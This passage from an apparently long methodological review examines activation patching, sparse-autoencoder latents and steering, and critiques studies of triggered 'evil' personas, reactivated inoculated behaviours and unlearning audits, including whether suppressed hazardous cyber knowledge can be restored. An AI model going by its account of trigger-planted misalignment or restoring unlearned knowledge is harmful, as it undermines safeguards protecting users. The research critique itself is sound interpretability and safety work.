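Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing measurement in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model on 500 malicious answers to questions that began with a trigger phrase and 500 harmless answers to the same questions without it. They then measured how far the model's activations pointed along a direction for an "evil" persona. The reading stayed near its baseline without the trigger and rose sharply with it, and higher readings went with more malicious answers.

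This shows the expected pattern inside a model, but Su and colleagues accept that it is only a correlation. They took the readings from the model's answers, so the persona direction might have been responding to malicious text the model had already written. A reading at the last token of the prompt would avoid this problem. One of their triggers, "persona: evil", also names the concept outright. They trained the link between trigger and behaviour on purpose, so the result is weak evidence on whether a fishing trip can activate a persona by association.

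*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measures activations before the answer begins. In Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, the prompts that most strongly brought back an inoculated behaviour also produced activations closest to those of the inoculated training context. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity in the prompts' wording or meaning did. It may help explain why some innocent-looking prompts act as triggers, since the model can represent two prompts alike even when their texts look different.

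However, whole activation vectors can be similar because of any feature they share, such as a question format or an instruction to play a role, so the similarity doesn't identify which feature returned. The study was correlational and covered two behaviours. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have to copy part of the triggering state into a run with a neutral prompt and see whether the behaviour follows.

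### Copying a forgotten class back into a model

Such copying experiments do exist for machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. For instance, someone might want a company to delete their personal information, and retraining the model from scratch without it would be expensive. Researchers usually check whether unlearning worked by looking at the model's outputs.

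Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Suppression or Deletion* that a model's outputs are not enough to tell whether unlearning has deleted information or only suppressed it. They count information as deleted if it is gone from every layer, and as suppressed if it remains in the middle layers but no longer reaches the output. They tested 12 unlearning methods on a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image instead of words. The model sorted images into ten classes, and each method tried to make it forget one of them. The target class was birds in the CIFAR-10 dataset and gas pumps in Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

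The team used sparse autoencoders to find 20 latents for birds and 40 for gas pumps. Ablating them in the original model lowered its accuracy on the class by between 83 and 99 percentage points and barely affected the other classes. They then ran the same image through the original and the unlearned model, and changed each of these latents in the unlearned model to

z_new = z_unlearned + α(z_original − z_unlearned)

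With α = 1, this would be ordinary patching, and the latent would take its value from the original model. Jang and colleagues set α to 10. If a latent is 4 in the original model and 1 in the unlearned model, its new value is 1 + 10 × 3 = 31, almost eight times the original value. If it is 4 in the original and 6 in the unlearned model, its new value is 6 + 10 × (−2) = −14, although latents are not normally negative.

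They patched layers 8, 9 and 10 separately. This table gives the model's accuracy on the forgotten class before the patch and at whichever layer gave the highest accuracy after it:

| Method | Birds, before | Birds, after | Gas pumps, before | Gas pumps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.0% |
| RandomLabel | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SalUn | 0% | 96.3% | 0% | 100% |
| L1-Sparse | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 96.9% |
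| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 0% | 95.9% |
| AdvNegGrad | 0% | 100% | 0% | 82.0% |
| Finetune | 46.9% | 94.0% | 0% | 84.7% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 86.7% | 0% | 82.3% |
| SSD | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 27.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the twelve methods end above 80% on both datasets. Jang and colleagues conclude that these methods only suppress the class. Many of them mainly change the training objective or the link between features and labels, which could leave the features intact. EU-K, which resets whole layers, is the only method with no recovery anywhere, and Jang and colleagues describe it as effective deletion.

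### Did the patch reveal the class or supply it?

The first row of the table, "Retrain", is the hardest to interpret. The team took a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled images, and fine-tuned it only on the nine CIFAR-10 classes other than birds. The model had never learned to label CIFAR-10's birds, and the team had not used an unlearning method to hide them. The patch still raised its accuracy on birds from 0% to 95.7% at layer 8 and to more than 99% at layers 9 and 10.

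Jang and colleagues attribute this to knowledge left over from pretraining. The model had already learned robust features from ImageNet-21K, and training on nine classes did not erase them. They conclude that retraining from a pretrained checkpoint is not enough to delete a class. They may well be right, since a network that has seen many photographs of animals probably has features for wings and feathers.

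But the patch doesn't test whether the retrained model still computes those features. The copied values come from the original model, which had processed the same image and could recognise birds. Accuracy can rise as long as the retrained model's later layers respond to these values, even if its own earlier layers represented the bird badly or not at all.

It is also strange that the patched model gives the right label. "Bird" was never a correct answer during retraining, so the model had no examples linking wings or feathers to that output. The patch may work by elimination, with greatly enlarged values making the activation so unlike the nine trained classes that the model picks the remaining label. Restoring an equally large set of unrelated latents would test this, but Jang and colleagues report no such control. Their ablations show that the original model relies on the chosen latents,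 but don't test whether the patch works by elimination.

The effect of depth is also ambiguous. On Imagenette, patching the retrained model gave 43% accuracy at layer 8, 85% at layer 9 and 99% at layer 10. The researchers infer that class information is concentrated in the deeper layers for this dataset. But accuracy would also rise with depth if the patch itself supplied the answer, because a later patch leaves fewer layers that could weaken or overwrite that answer.

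The retrained model doesn't have a suppressed bird feature under the definition used here, because nothing is holding such a feature back. At most, the model has features that would help it recognise birds but never learned to connect them to the label.

A fairer test of suppression would use only what the unlearned model computes itself. Researchers could multiply its bird latents by ten instead of copying them from the original model. The label might return if the latents are weak, but multiplying them would change nothing if they are zero. A probe trained on the unlearned model's activations could also show whether they still distinguish birds from other images. Another test would be to copy the bird latents into the model's activations for images of lorries. If the model then calls a lorry a bird, the patch can supply the class by itself.

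Failed restorations are just as hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, patching the Bad-T model at any of the three layers lowered its accuracy on birds from 9.5% to below 1%. The model still labeled some birds correctly before the patch, so it hadn't deleted the class, and the patch must have disrupted whatever it was using. The extreme values may have caused the disruption, or the unlearned model may represent birds in directions that the copied latents no longer match. The team also fed the autoencoder's reconstruction into the next layer, which removes whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

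A similar doubt applies to EU-K. If the reset layers come after the patched one, they may be unable to use the restored features. The patch would then have no effect even if the earlier layers still contained everything needed to recognise a bird. Jang and colleagues themselves recommend caution about autoencoders, since other researchers have extracted apparent features from networks with random weights.

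### Random directions in a diffusion language model

The restoration experiment had no random control, but Seo and Kim (2026) included one in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, where they tried to suppress knowledge instead of restoring it. They used LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

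They wanted the model to forget hazardous knowledge about computer security, as measured by the multiple-choice test WMDP-Cyber. At each of three layers, they chose the 64 latents that were most active on security texts compared with general ones, and trained the model to reduce its activations along the latents' decoder directions. For comparison, they did the same with 64 random directions and with the directions of 64 random latents. At a fairly strong setting, this was the accuracy on WMDP-Cyber and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

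| Suppressed directions | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random latents | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Selected latents | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Suppressing the selected latents lowered the security score by 16.2 points, almost to the 25% expected from guessing. But suppressing random directions lowered it by 10.7 points, about two thirds as much, so only part of the 16.2-point drop could be evidence that the selected latents held the knowledge. Suppressing the selected latents also damaged general knowledge more than suppressing random directions did.

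Much of the drop may come from the models failing to answer rather than from forgetting. When Seo and Kim asked for written answers to 100 security questions, the model with suppressed security latents returned nothing for 91, and the model with suppressed random directions returned nothing for 90. In the multiple-choice test, the original model typically gave the four answer letters a combined probability of 98%, but this fell to 0.2% with the selected latents suppressed. The test takes the most likely of the four letters as the answer, so it produces a score even when the model is very unlikely to give any of them.

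Their analysis also shows how a latent can fire on the right texts but have the wrong direction for suppression. Suppose activations have a component of 2 along the latent's direction on security texts and −3 on general texts, and the latent fires only on positive values. The latent is 2 on security texts and 0 on general ones, so it looks specific to security. But the training penalty depends on the square of the component, which is 4 for security texts and 9 for general ones, so suppressing the direction affects the model more on general texts. Seo and Kim found the same kind of mismatch in the real model at two of the three stages of text generation they examined.

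The latents most associated with security also changed as the model filled in its answer. The sets chosen at early and late stages shared far fewer latents than two sets chosen from different samples at the same stage. Matching the suppression to the current stage brought no clear benefit. Restoring a feature in such a model would still require recording the step as well as the layer and position, because a latent that is inactive early may be active later. Seo and Kim did not attempt restoration, so their results don't show whether the suppressed knowledge could return.

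### Cues without patches and patches without cues

Dubiński and colleagues have good examples of contextual cues but no internal measurements, and they ran most of their experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose activations are not public. Wang and colleagues had access to GPT-4o's activations and showed that persona latents can change its behaviour, but they activated the latents by steering. Jang and colleagues copied values between models without using a cue. The two studies that measure a model's internal state under different triggers are correlational.

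An experiment that combines this work looks feasible because Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the effect of the Python template in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public. Researchers could train an autoencoder for the fine-tuned model, find its persona latents on one set of prompts, and measure them on another set with and without the template. They could then lower the latents to their no-template values while keeping the template in the prompt. If the misaligned answers persist, the template must work at least partly through something other than these latents. Researchers could also raise the latents to their with-template values in prompts that lack the template, to test whether the latents are enough to produce misaligned answers.

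Counting misaligned answers would be too crude a measure for cues as weak as a fishing trip, which changed only a few answers in a hundred. Nadaf's main measure would suit this better. For each question, he compares the log-probabilities of one fixed misaligned answer and one fixed aligned answer of similar length:

margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

A patch could move this margin long before the model writes a misaligned answer. Reporting the two terms separately would still be worthwhile, as with the logit difference.

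## Can a patch switch on something the model never uses?

A successful patch shows that the model can respond to a copied value, but not that this response explains what the model does on an ordinary prompt. For example, the unlearning experiment restored forgotten image classes using ten times the measured difference, so the patch itself may have supplied the class. Much smaller patches can also mislead, even if every copied value comes from one of the model's own runs.

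### A dormant pathway in two dimensions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a patch can change the output through a pathway that does nothing in normal runs. The construction needs a causally disconnected direction, whose value differs between the two prompts but has no effect on later layers. It also needs a dormant direction, which has the same value on both prompts but would affect later layers if it changed.

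Suppose a component outputs two numbers, (x, y), and adds 3y to the logit for "knife". It outputs (1, 0) for a kitchen scene with a cue and (−1, 0) for a scene without the cue. We call x disconnected because it changes with the cue but doesn't affect the logit, and y dormant because it can affect the logit but stays at 0 in both scenes. The component adds nothing to the logit in either scene, so if the cue makes "knife" more likely, the effect must come from elsewhere in the model.

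A researcher now patches from the cue scene into the other one along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2:

h' = h + (v · h_source − v · h)·v

The reading v · h is 1/√2 in the source run and −1/√2 in the target run. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2·v, or (1, 1), and the result is

h' = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The component now adds 3 to the logit for "knife", although it added 0 in both original runs. Patching x alone has no effect because the output does not depend on x, and patching y alone has no effect because y is 0 in both runs. The diagonal patch works because it reads a difference in x and writes half of it into y.

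Two natural checks would miss the problem. Measuring the reading along v on unpatched prompts would seem to confirm the result, because the cue does raise that reading. Patching in the opposite direction also seems to confirm it, because this moves the cue scene's activation to (0, −1) and lowers the logit by 3. Copying the whole activation reveals the problem, because it gives (1, 0), which has no effect. A researcher can also compare the component's contribution in all three runs. If the patch produces a contribution that was absent from the source run, it has done more than carry over the cue's effect.

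### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the John and Mary task that Zhang and Nanda also used. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. The patch was meant to transfer the order of the two names, which should make the model choose the wrong name.

They trained one direction inside the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions don't affect later layers. Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component, so the team used the directions that don't affect three attention heads that copy the name.

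This table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A fall of 100% means the two names have equal logits on average.

| Patched part | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Ignored part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the patch leaves out the part that later layers don't use. That part can't affect the output by itself, so it must supply a difference between the prompts, as x does in the example above. Copying the whole MLP activation even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, leaving out the unused part barely changes the results.

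The team also found that, without the patch, only the attention heads already known to carry information about name order wrote different amounts to the residual stream direction depending on that order. The MLP did so only under the patch.

In another test, Makelov and colleagues made a copy of the MLP with random weights and trained a direction inside it. They then patched along that direction and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The effect was even stronger than with the real weights. This is good evidence that a patch can succeed without revealing anything the MLP has learned. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

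### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes developers of DAS, reject that name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such directions are an ordinary part of a network's geometry. Activations usually vary in some directions that later layers don't use, so even a good direction can have an unused part.

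They make the point with Makelov and colleagues' own toy network. For an input x, its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2 times the second plus the third, so the third unit carries the input to the output. Patching that unit from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching between the same runs along the diagonal of the first two units instead gives hidden values of (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5.

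Wu and colleagues then apply the test used on GPT-2 to the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine direction. Removing the part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of only 1.8, so the genuine direction would count as illusory under this test.

That result depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Patching normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling this one to that length brings the output back to 5. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the diagonal, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions here, so the toy network provides little support for the test. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the coordinates makes the two directions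 swap roles. They argue that GPT-2 is different because a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, which seem to do different jobs.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. They add that the logit difference can halve without any real change in behaviour, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, so a 46.7% fall in the logit difference would leave it at roughly 6 to 1, which is a large change for one component. Makelov and colleagues point out that three such components together could change the answer.

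Their objection is stronger for a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. In the name task, Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, but here they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Patching along it may therefore only reproduce the source prompt's answer.

The two groups got similar results but disagree about what the MLP direction means. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching changed the answer in about 4% of cases in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, close to the original results. The MLP direction could be one of two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, which Wu and colleagues would consider a real discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, partly because random weights produce the same result.

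This disagreement matters less for a claim about reactivation. If two effects cancel when the cue is present, the cue doesn't change the output through them. A patch that changes only one of them shows something the model can do but doesn't explain its response to the cue.

### Could a latent have the same problem?

A sparse autoencoder's latent has separate directions for reading (the encoder) and writing (the decoder). The encoder could respond to something that later layers don't use, while the decoder direction includes a dormant component. Suppose later layers don't use the first coordinate of the activation, and the second is dormant. A cue moves the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the latent rises from 0 to 1. If the decoder direction is (1, 0.2), patching the latent into the run without the cue produces (1, 0.2). The source run lacked the 0.2 because a reconstruction error of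 (0, −0.2) cancelled it.

Copying the error along with the latent would remove the false effect in this example, but in a real model it would also copy information about other features. The problem is probably smaller for latents than for DAS directions, because autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations, not to change the output. But a researcher who tests thousands of latents and keeps those with the largest patching effects will favour any that have this flaw.

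Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, where the patched activation carries everything earlier layers have written at that position. They also recommend identifying which components write to the direction and which read from it.

### Activations that no prompt produces

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study a wider problem they call divergence, of which dormant directions are one example. A patched activation combines parts of two runs, so it may be one that no prompt produces. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the disc. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre, although each coordinate is within its normal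 range.

Grant and colleagues found divergence with three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching along DAS directions. They don't conclude that these methods' results are wrong. For many claims, divergence is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, but it can mislead if it activates a hidden pathway.

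One of their examples is a small network that outputs class A if any of three hidden units fires. The third unit fires only if h₁ + h₂ is greater than h₃ + h₄. The natural inputs for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The two sums are equal for both, so the third unit doesn't fire. It also doesn't fire for either class B input, (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1).

A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between their averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). For the first B input, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The sums are now 1 and 0.5, so the third unit fires and the other two do not. The network answers A, as the researcher predicted, but through a pathway that no natural A input activates.

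Such a change can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gives the expected answer when a context value is below 0.75, but gives a third answer, C, when the value is above 0.75. Without the patch, the network never gives C when that value is below 1. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing a patch in several contexts and reporting how far the patched activation is from natural ones.

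They also propose a remedy for methods that train a direction. During training, they penalise the distance between the patched activation, ĥ, and a target, h_CL. The target is the average of natural activations that have the properties the patched one should have. They call the penalty the counterfactual latent loss:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

Training minimises the usual DAS loss plus εL_CL, where L_CL is the penalty and ε sets its strength. In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, a small ε brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, a version of the penalty that covers only the trained directions reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. It also made the directions work better on classes left out of training.

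Grant and colleagues accept that smaller divergence only lowers the risk of a hidden pathway, and that they have no general way to identify harmful cases. The penalty also can't correct a patch on an existing latent, because there is no direction left to train. But a researcher could still compare the patch with a target. For the knife latent, they could average the activations from other kitchen scenes in which a real cue activates the latent, and check whether the patch moves the activation towards that average.

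### Keeping the patch within the range of real cues

The simplest precaution is to limit the value copied into the latent. If held-out cues raise the knife latent to between 1 and 5, setting it to 3 tests something that happens on real prompts, but setting it to 30 does not. According to Grant and colleagues, some patching experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

A normal latent value can still produce an abnormal combination, so the whole activation needs a check too. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a software library that does this with the Mahalanobis distance:

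D = √((h' − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h' − μ))

Here μ is the average of the natural activations and Σ is their covariance, which describes how they vary together. Suppose two numbers each have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The point (1, 1) is about 1.0 from the average by this measure, but (1, −1) is about 4.5 away, because the two numbers rarely have opposite signs.

The library labels a distant patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. Effect size alone doesn't justify these labels, because a small effect may become large in another context, and a large effect may be the one the researcher was looking for. The distance is more useful as a reason to repeat the patch at a lower strength.

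Another useful check is to compare the latents that the patch and the real cue activate in the next few layers. If they are similar, the patch is more likely to be acting through the normal route. If the patch activates several latents that stay inactive on every cue prompt, a hidden pathway is a serious possibility.

### When a label doesn't predict the effect

Researchers often name a latent after the texts that activate it most strongly, then steer with it once to confirm the name. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested whether such names still hold at other steering strengths. One latent in Qwen3-1.7B fired most on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added its decoder direction, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a chosen strength, at every token while the model answered questions about itself:

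| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1000 | 0% |

A positive push reduced disclaimers, which shouldn't have happened if the latent simply produced them. At +500, the model often wrote in a contemplative voice instead, with phrases such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. The push was large relative to the activations' average length of about 1,577, so some of the fall in disclaimers may just reflect damage to the model.

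The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B. At a strength of −200, a latent with a similar label reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected. But it also raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, an effect that could not be predicted from the label. Almost 90% of these answers were free of heavy repetition.

This shows that a label can miss an important effect, but not how often this happens. A screen of 50 latents in Qwen found no other convincing case, though Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen say that steering strong enough to change Qwen's style had already degraded its text. The Gemma result also comes from subtracting a fixed amount at every token. Where the latent was inactive, this pushed the activation below anything the latent can represent, since latents are never negative.

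For a latent labelled "knives", the researcher should first confirm that the natural cue changes its activation, then set it to the value the cue produces and test its effect in the same scene.

### Random directions of the same size

Any sufficiently large change may disturb a model, so a patch should be compared with other changes of equal size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made this comparison for three Qwen latents with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. When they suppressed all three together at −500, some answers to unrelated requests turned into templates filled with meaningless codes. For example, a recipe listed "Vc. 100+" next to its main ingredient.

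Adding three directions together makes a larger change than adding one. The three had a combined length of 1.91, which made the total change about 955, so the researchers compared it with random directions at −1000. Those changed the length and angle of the activations by similar amounts. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three latents suppressed, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions.

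Random directions still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. The difference was in the kind of damage, so a general measure of damage would have missed much of it. The researchers also suppressed five other sets of three latents, chosen because they were active on ordinary requests. Suppressing these sets caused other damage, often more severe, but none of the 360 answers contained the codes.

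For the knife latent, the controls would be random vectors with the same norm as the patch and other latents that fire in kitchen scenes. If they raise the logit for "knife" about as much, the patch isn't specific to knives. These controls won't catch a dormant pathway, because a random direction is unlikely to combine the right disconnected and dormant parts. A direction selected for its effect will therefore have a much larger effect than the random ones, even if the model never uses it.

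### When later layers hide the effect

A patch can also miss a real effect if later layers compensate for the change, as backup heads do. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and others that found such self-repair in large language models.

Self-repair may explain why different methods give different results about which components matter. Nadaf studied two reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. He ranked their components by how much each directly added to the score, and again by how much the score changed when he patched each one. The average rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027, where 1 would mean identical rankings. He suggests that redundant pathways compensate for the patch, but the nonlinear processing between a component and the score could also make the rankings differ.

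Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen think that compensation also explains their result with three latents, because suppressing any one of them at −500 left the unrelated answers intact. But suppressing all three together was almost twice as large a push. When they suppressed the philosophy latent alone at −1000, which is closer in size to the joint push, the codes appeared in 1 of 90 answers. That is a lower rate than 7 of 72, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence for compensation is only suggestive.

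Patching in both directions helps detect self-repair. Like an OR circuit, self-repair can produce a pattern where switching the knife latent on promotes the word but switching it off has little effect. Patching several related latents together would test whether another latent promotes the word when the knife latent is off. If the effect is small in both directions, later layers may be cancelling the knife latent's direct effect, so a null result doesn't rule out a direct effect.

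With a suppressed feature, this cancellation may be what we want to study. Suppose the knife latent directly adds 2 to the logit for "knife" and a later head responds by removing 1.8, so the total effect is 0.2. A patch that holds the later head fixed would show the full 2, but it would also remove the suppression. Both numbers are useful, because 2 is the latent's direct effect in promoting the word and 0.2 is what remains of that effect in the model's output.

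## When is a reactivated feature only a threshold being crossed?

A latent can switch on after a cue even if the cue barely changed its pre-activation. In an invented example, a cue in a kitchen scene raises the knife latent's pre-activation from 1.9 to 2.1, past a threshold of 2.0. An extra adjective might also have added 0.2. In a second scene, the cue raises the pre-activation from −3 to 5. The latent again goes from zero to a positive value, but few unrelated changes to the text would add 8.

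| Case | Pre-activation | Margin | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1.9 → 2.1 | −0.1 → 0.1 | 0 → 2.1 |
| Far below the threshold | −3 → 5 | −5 → 3 | 0 → 5 |

Li's margin measures distance from the threshold and is negative while the latent is silent. A paper that reports only whether the latent fired doesn't distinguish a small push across the threshold from a large one. The latent's value is little help, because it rises by 2.1 for a push of 0.2 and by 5 for a push of 8. Researchers therefore need to report the pre-activation and the margin, with and without the cue. The two groups that Bolik and colleagues use for lost latents are too coarse for this purpose, since with a threshold of 2 they put pre-activations of −1.9 and 1.9 together as "near zero".

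### How far a paraphrase moves a latent

A margin of −0.1 is small only if ordinary changes to the text move the pre-activation by more than that. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured such movements by rewording texts without changing their meaning. They then checked which latents were active on the original but silent on the paraphrase. One of their tests used a Gemma Scope autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, with 148 pairs of texts and 9,174 cases of an active latent:

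| Margin on the original text | Silent on the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| below 0.196 | 61.8% |
| 0.196 to 0.546 | 48.5% |
| 0.546 to 1.411 | 28.6% |
| 1.411 to 3.131 | 11.3% |
| 3.131 to 7.584 | 3.8% |
| above 7.584 | 1.5% |

If a latent is active on the original and silent on the paraphrase, then going from the paraphrase to the original switches it on without changing the meaning, so rewording alone can look like reactivation. The table doesn't show how often this happens to a silent latent, because it counts only latents that were active on the original, and most silent latents are probably much further from their thresholds.

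Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may also be correct, because a latent may represent a word that the paraphrase removed. In their main experiments, they averaged each text's activations over its tokens before applying the autoencoder, so the rates at a single token could differ.

They give a formula for the chance that a paraphrase silences a latent with margin m:

chance of dropping out = Φ((−m − μ) / σ)

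Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the change in margin that paraphrases cause, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same reasoning gives the chance that a silent latent, whose m is negative, switches on:

chance of switching on = Φ((m + μ) / σ)

Suppose paraphrases of the kitchen scene change the knife latent's margin by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A paraphrase would then switch the latent on about 40% of the time from a margin of −0.1, but almost never from −5. A researcher could estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ from a few dozen paraphrases of the neutral prompt before testing any cue. The formula assumes a normal distribution, so very small probabilities are less trustworthy than the 40%.

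The effect was stronger in the TopK autoencoders that Huang and colleagues trained on GPT-2, whose cut-off varies from text to text. Of the active latents closest to the cut-off, 94.1% became inactive when the text was paraphrased, as did 0.6% of those furthest from it. In one example, a latent ranked 128th, the last active place, at 0.022 above the cut-off, and fell to 155th after the paraphrase.

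When k, the number of latents kept, rose from 32 to 128, the share of active rare latents that survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Rare latents here are those that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of activations. The share of texts on which the last selected latent and the first rejected one were less than 0.01 apart rose from 10% to 54%. The total number of latents in the autoencoder made little difference. A knife latent would probably be at least as rare as these latents.

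This makes it harder to choose an autoencoder, because Chanin and colleagues found more feature absorption in sparser ones. A small k makes it more likely that another latent has absorbed the knife feature, while a large k leaves more latents close to the cut-off. Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the second problem by training latents that are active on a text to rank above their nearest competitors on its paraphrase. On GPT-2 texts not used to design the method, survival of rare latents rose from 46.7% to 55.5%. The method made almost no difference in Gemma 2 9B.

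### A jump in the autoencoder

A latent can switch on without much changing in the model. When its pre-activation crosses the threshold by moving from 1.9 to 2.1, the latent switches on abruptly in the autoencoder, but the model's own activation has moved only slightly. No later layer of the model uses the autoencoder's threshold.

Li measured how often this occurs by setting one latent to zero and looking at the next layer's autoencoder. In five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, this changed which latents were selected in 74–89% of cases. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for 73–84% of the total squared change. Their values typically moved six to ten times as far as their pre-activations. In a pair of plain ReLU autoencoders, which have no jump at zero, at least one latent crossed zero in 69% of cases, but these latents accounted for only 5% of the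 change.

Li also decoded the latents that switched on or off back into a change in the model's activation. In the TopK pairs, this decoded change was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. In the subject–verb agreement test, the latents that switched on accounted for only 8% of the effect on the model's output. This was one task in one small model, but it suggests that a list of newly active latents can make a cue's effect look much larger than it was.

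The jump also distorts a patch that adds (z_source − z_target)·d to the activation. When the cue raises the pre-activation from 1.9 to 2.1, the patch adds 2.1d. If adding d raises the pre-activation by 1, the patched run reaches 4.0. That is an increase of 2.1, more than ten times the cue's 0.2, so the knife latent might change the output under the patch but not under the cue. When the cue raises the pre-activation from −3 to 5, the patch adds 5d, and the patched run reaches only 2.0, which leaves the latent inactive.

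Patching the difference in pre-activations would avoid both errors:

h' = h + (p_source − p_target)·d

This adds 0.2d in the first case and 8d in the second, so the patched pre-activations are 2.1 and 5, as in the source runs. If adding d raises the pre-activation by some amount other than 1, the researcher has to divide these coefficients by that amount.

### A feature hidden behind one bias

A network can also have thresholds of its own. In the toy network that Samanta and colleagues trained to stop reporting property B, each of the 16 properties is present in an input with probability 0.1, at a strength between 0.2 and 1. The network compresses the 16 strengths, x, into four numbers, h, and tries to rebuild them as x̂:

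h = Ex  
x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

In the main experiment, the researchers fixed the encoder E, with B and A pointing in opposite directions. They first trained the rest of the network to rebuild all 16 properties, then added a penalty on B's output:

loss = average of [(1/16) Σ(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + x̂_B²]

The first term still rewards correct output for B, so the penalty doesn't require that output to be zero. If B has strength t, the loss on B is smallest when its output is t/17, which would have left B as easy to detect as before. But training often pushed B's output to zero on almost every input.

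The information was still there, however. For an input that contains only B, at strength m, the pre-activation of B's output is

p_B = q·m + b_B

where q is how strongly B raises its own output's pre-activation, and b_B is the bias. In all 100 networks, q remained positive. B still pushed its output up, but the bias kept the sum below zero.

The researchers tried to bring B back either by restoring the old bias or by taking the absolute value of the suppressed pre-activation. This invented example shows what each does when q is 1, the suppressed bias is −1.2 and the old bias was −0.1:

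| Input | Suppressed pre-activation | Suppressed output | Output with old bias | Output with absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone, strength 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| A alone, strength 0.8 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

With the old bias, only B produces an output. With the absolute value, B still produces one, but A and an empty input both produce larger ones.

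The trained networks behaved in the same way. These are the averages over 100 networks on mixed inputs, where the errors are mean squared errors in B's output:

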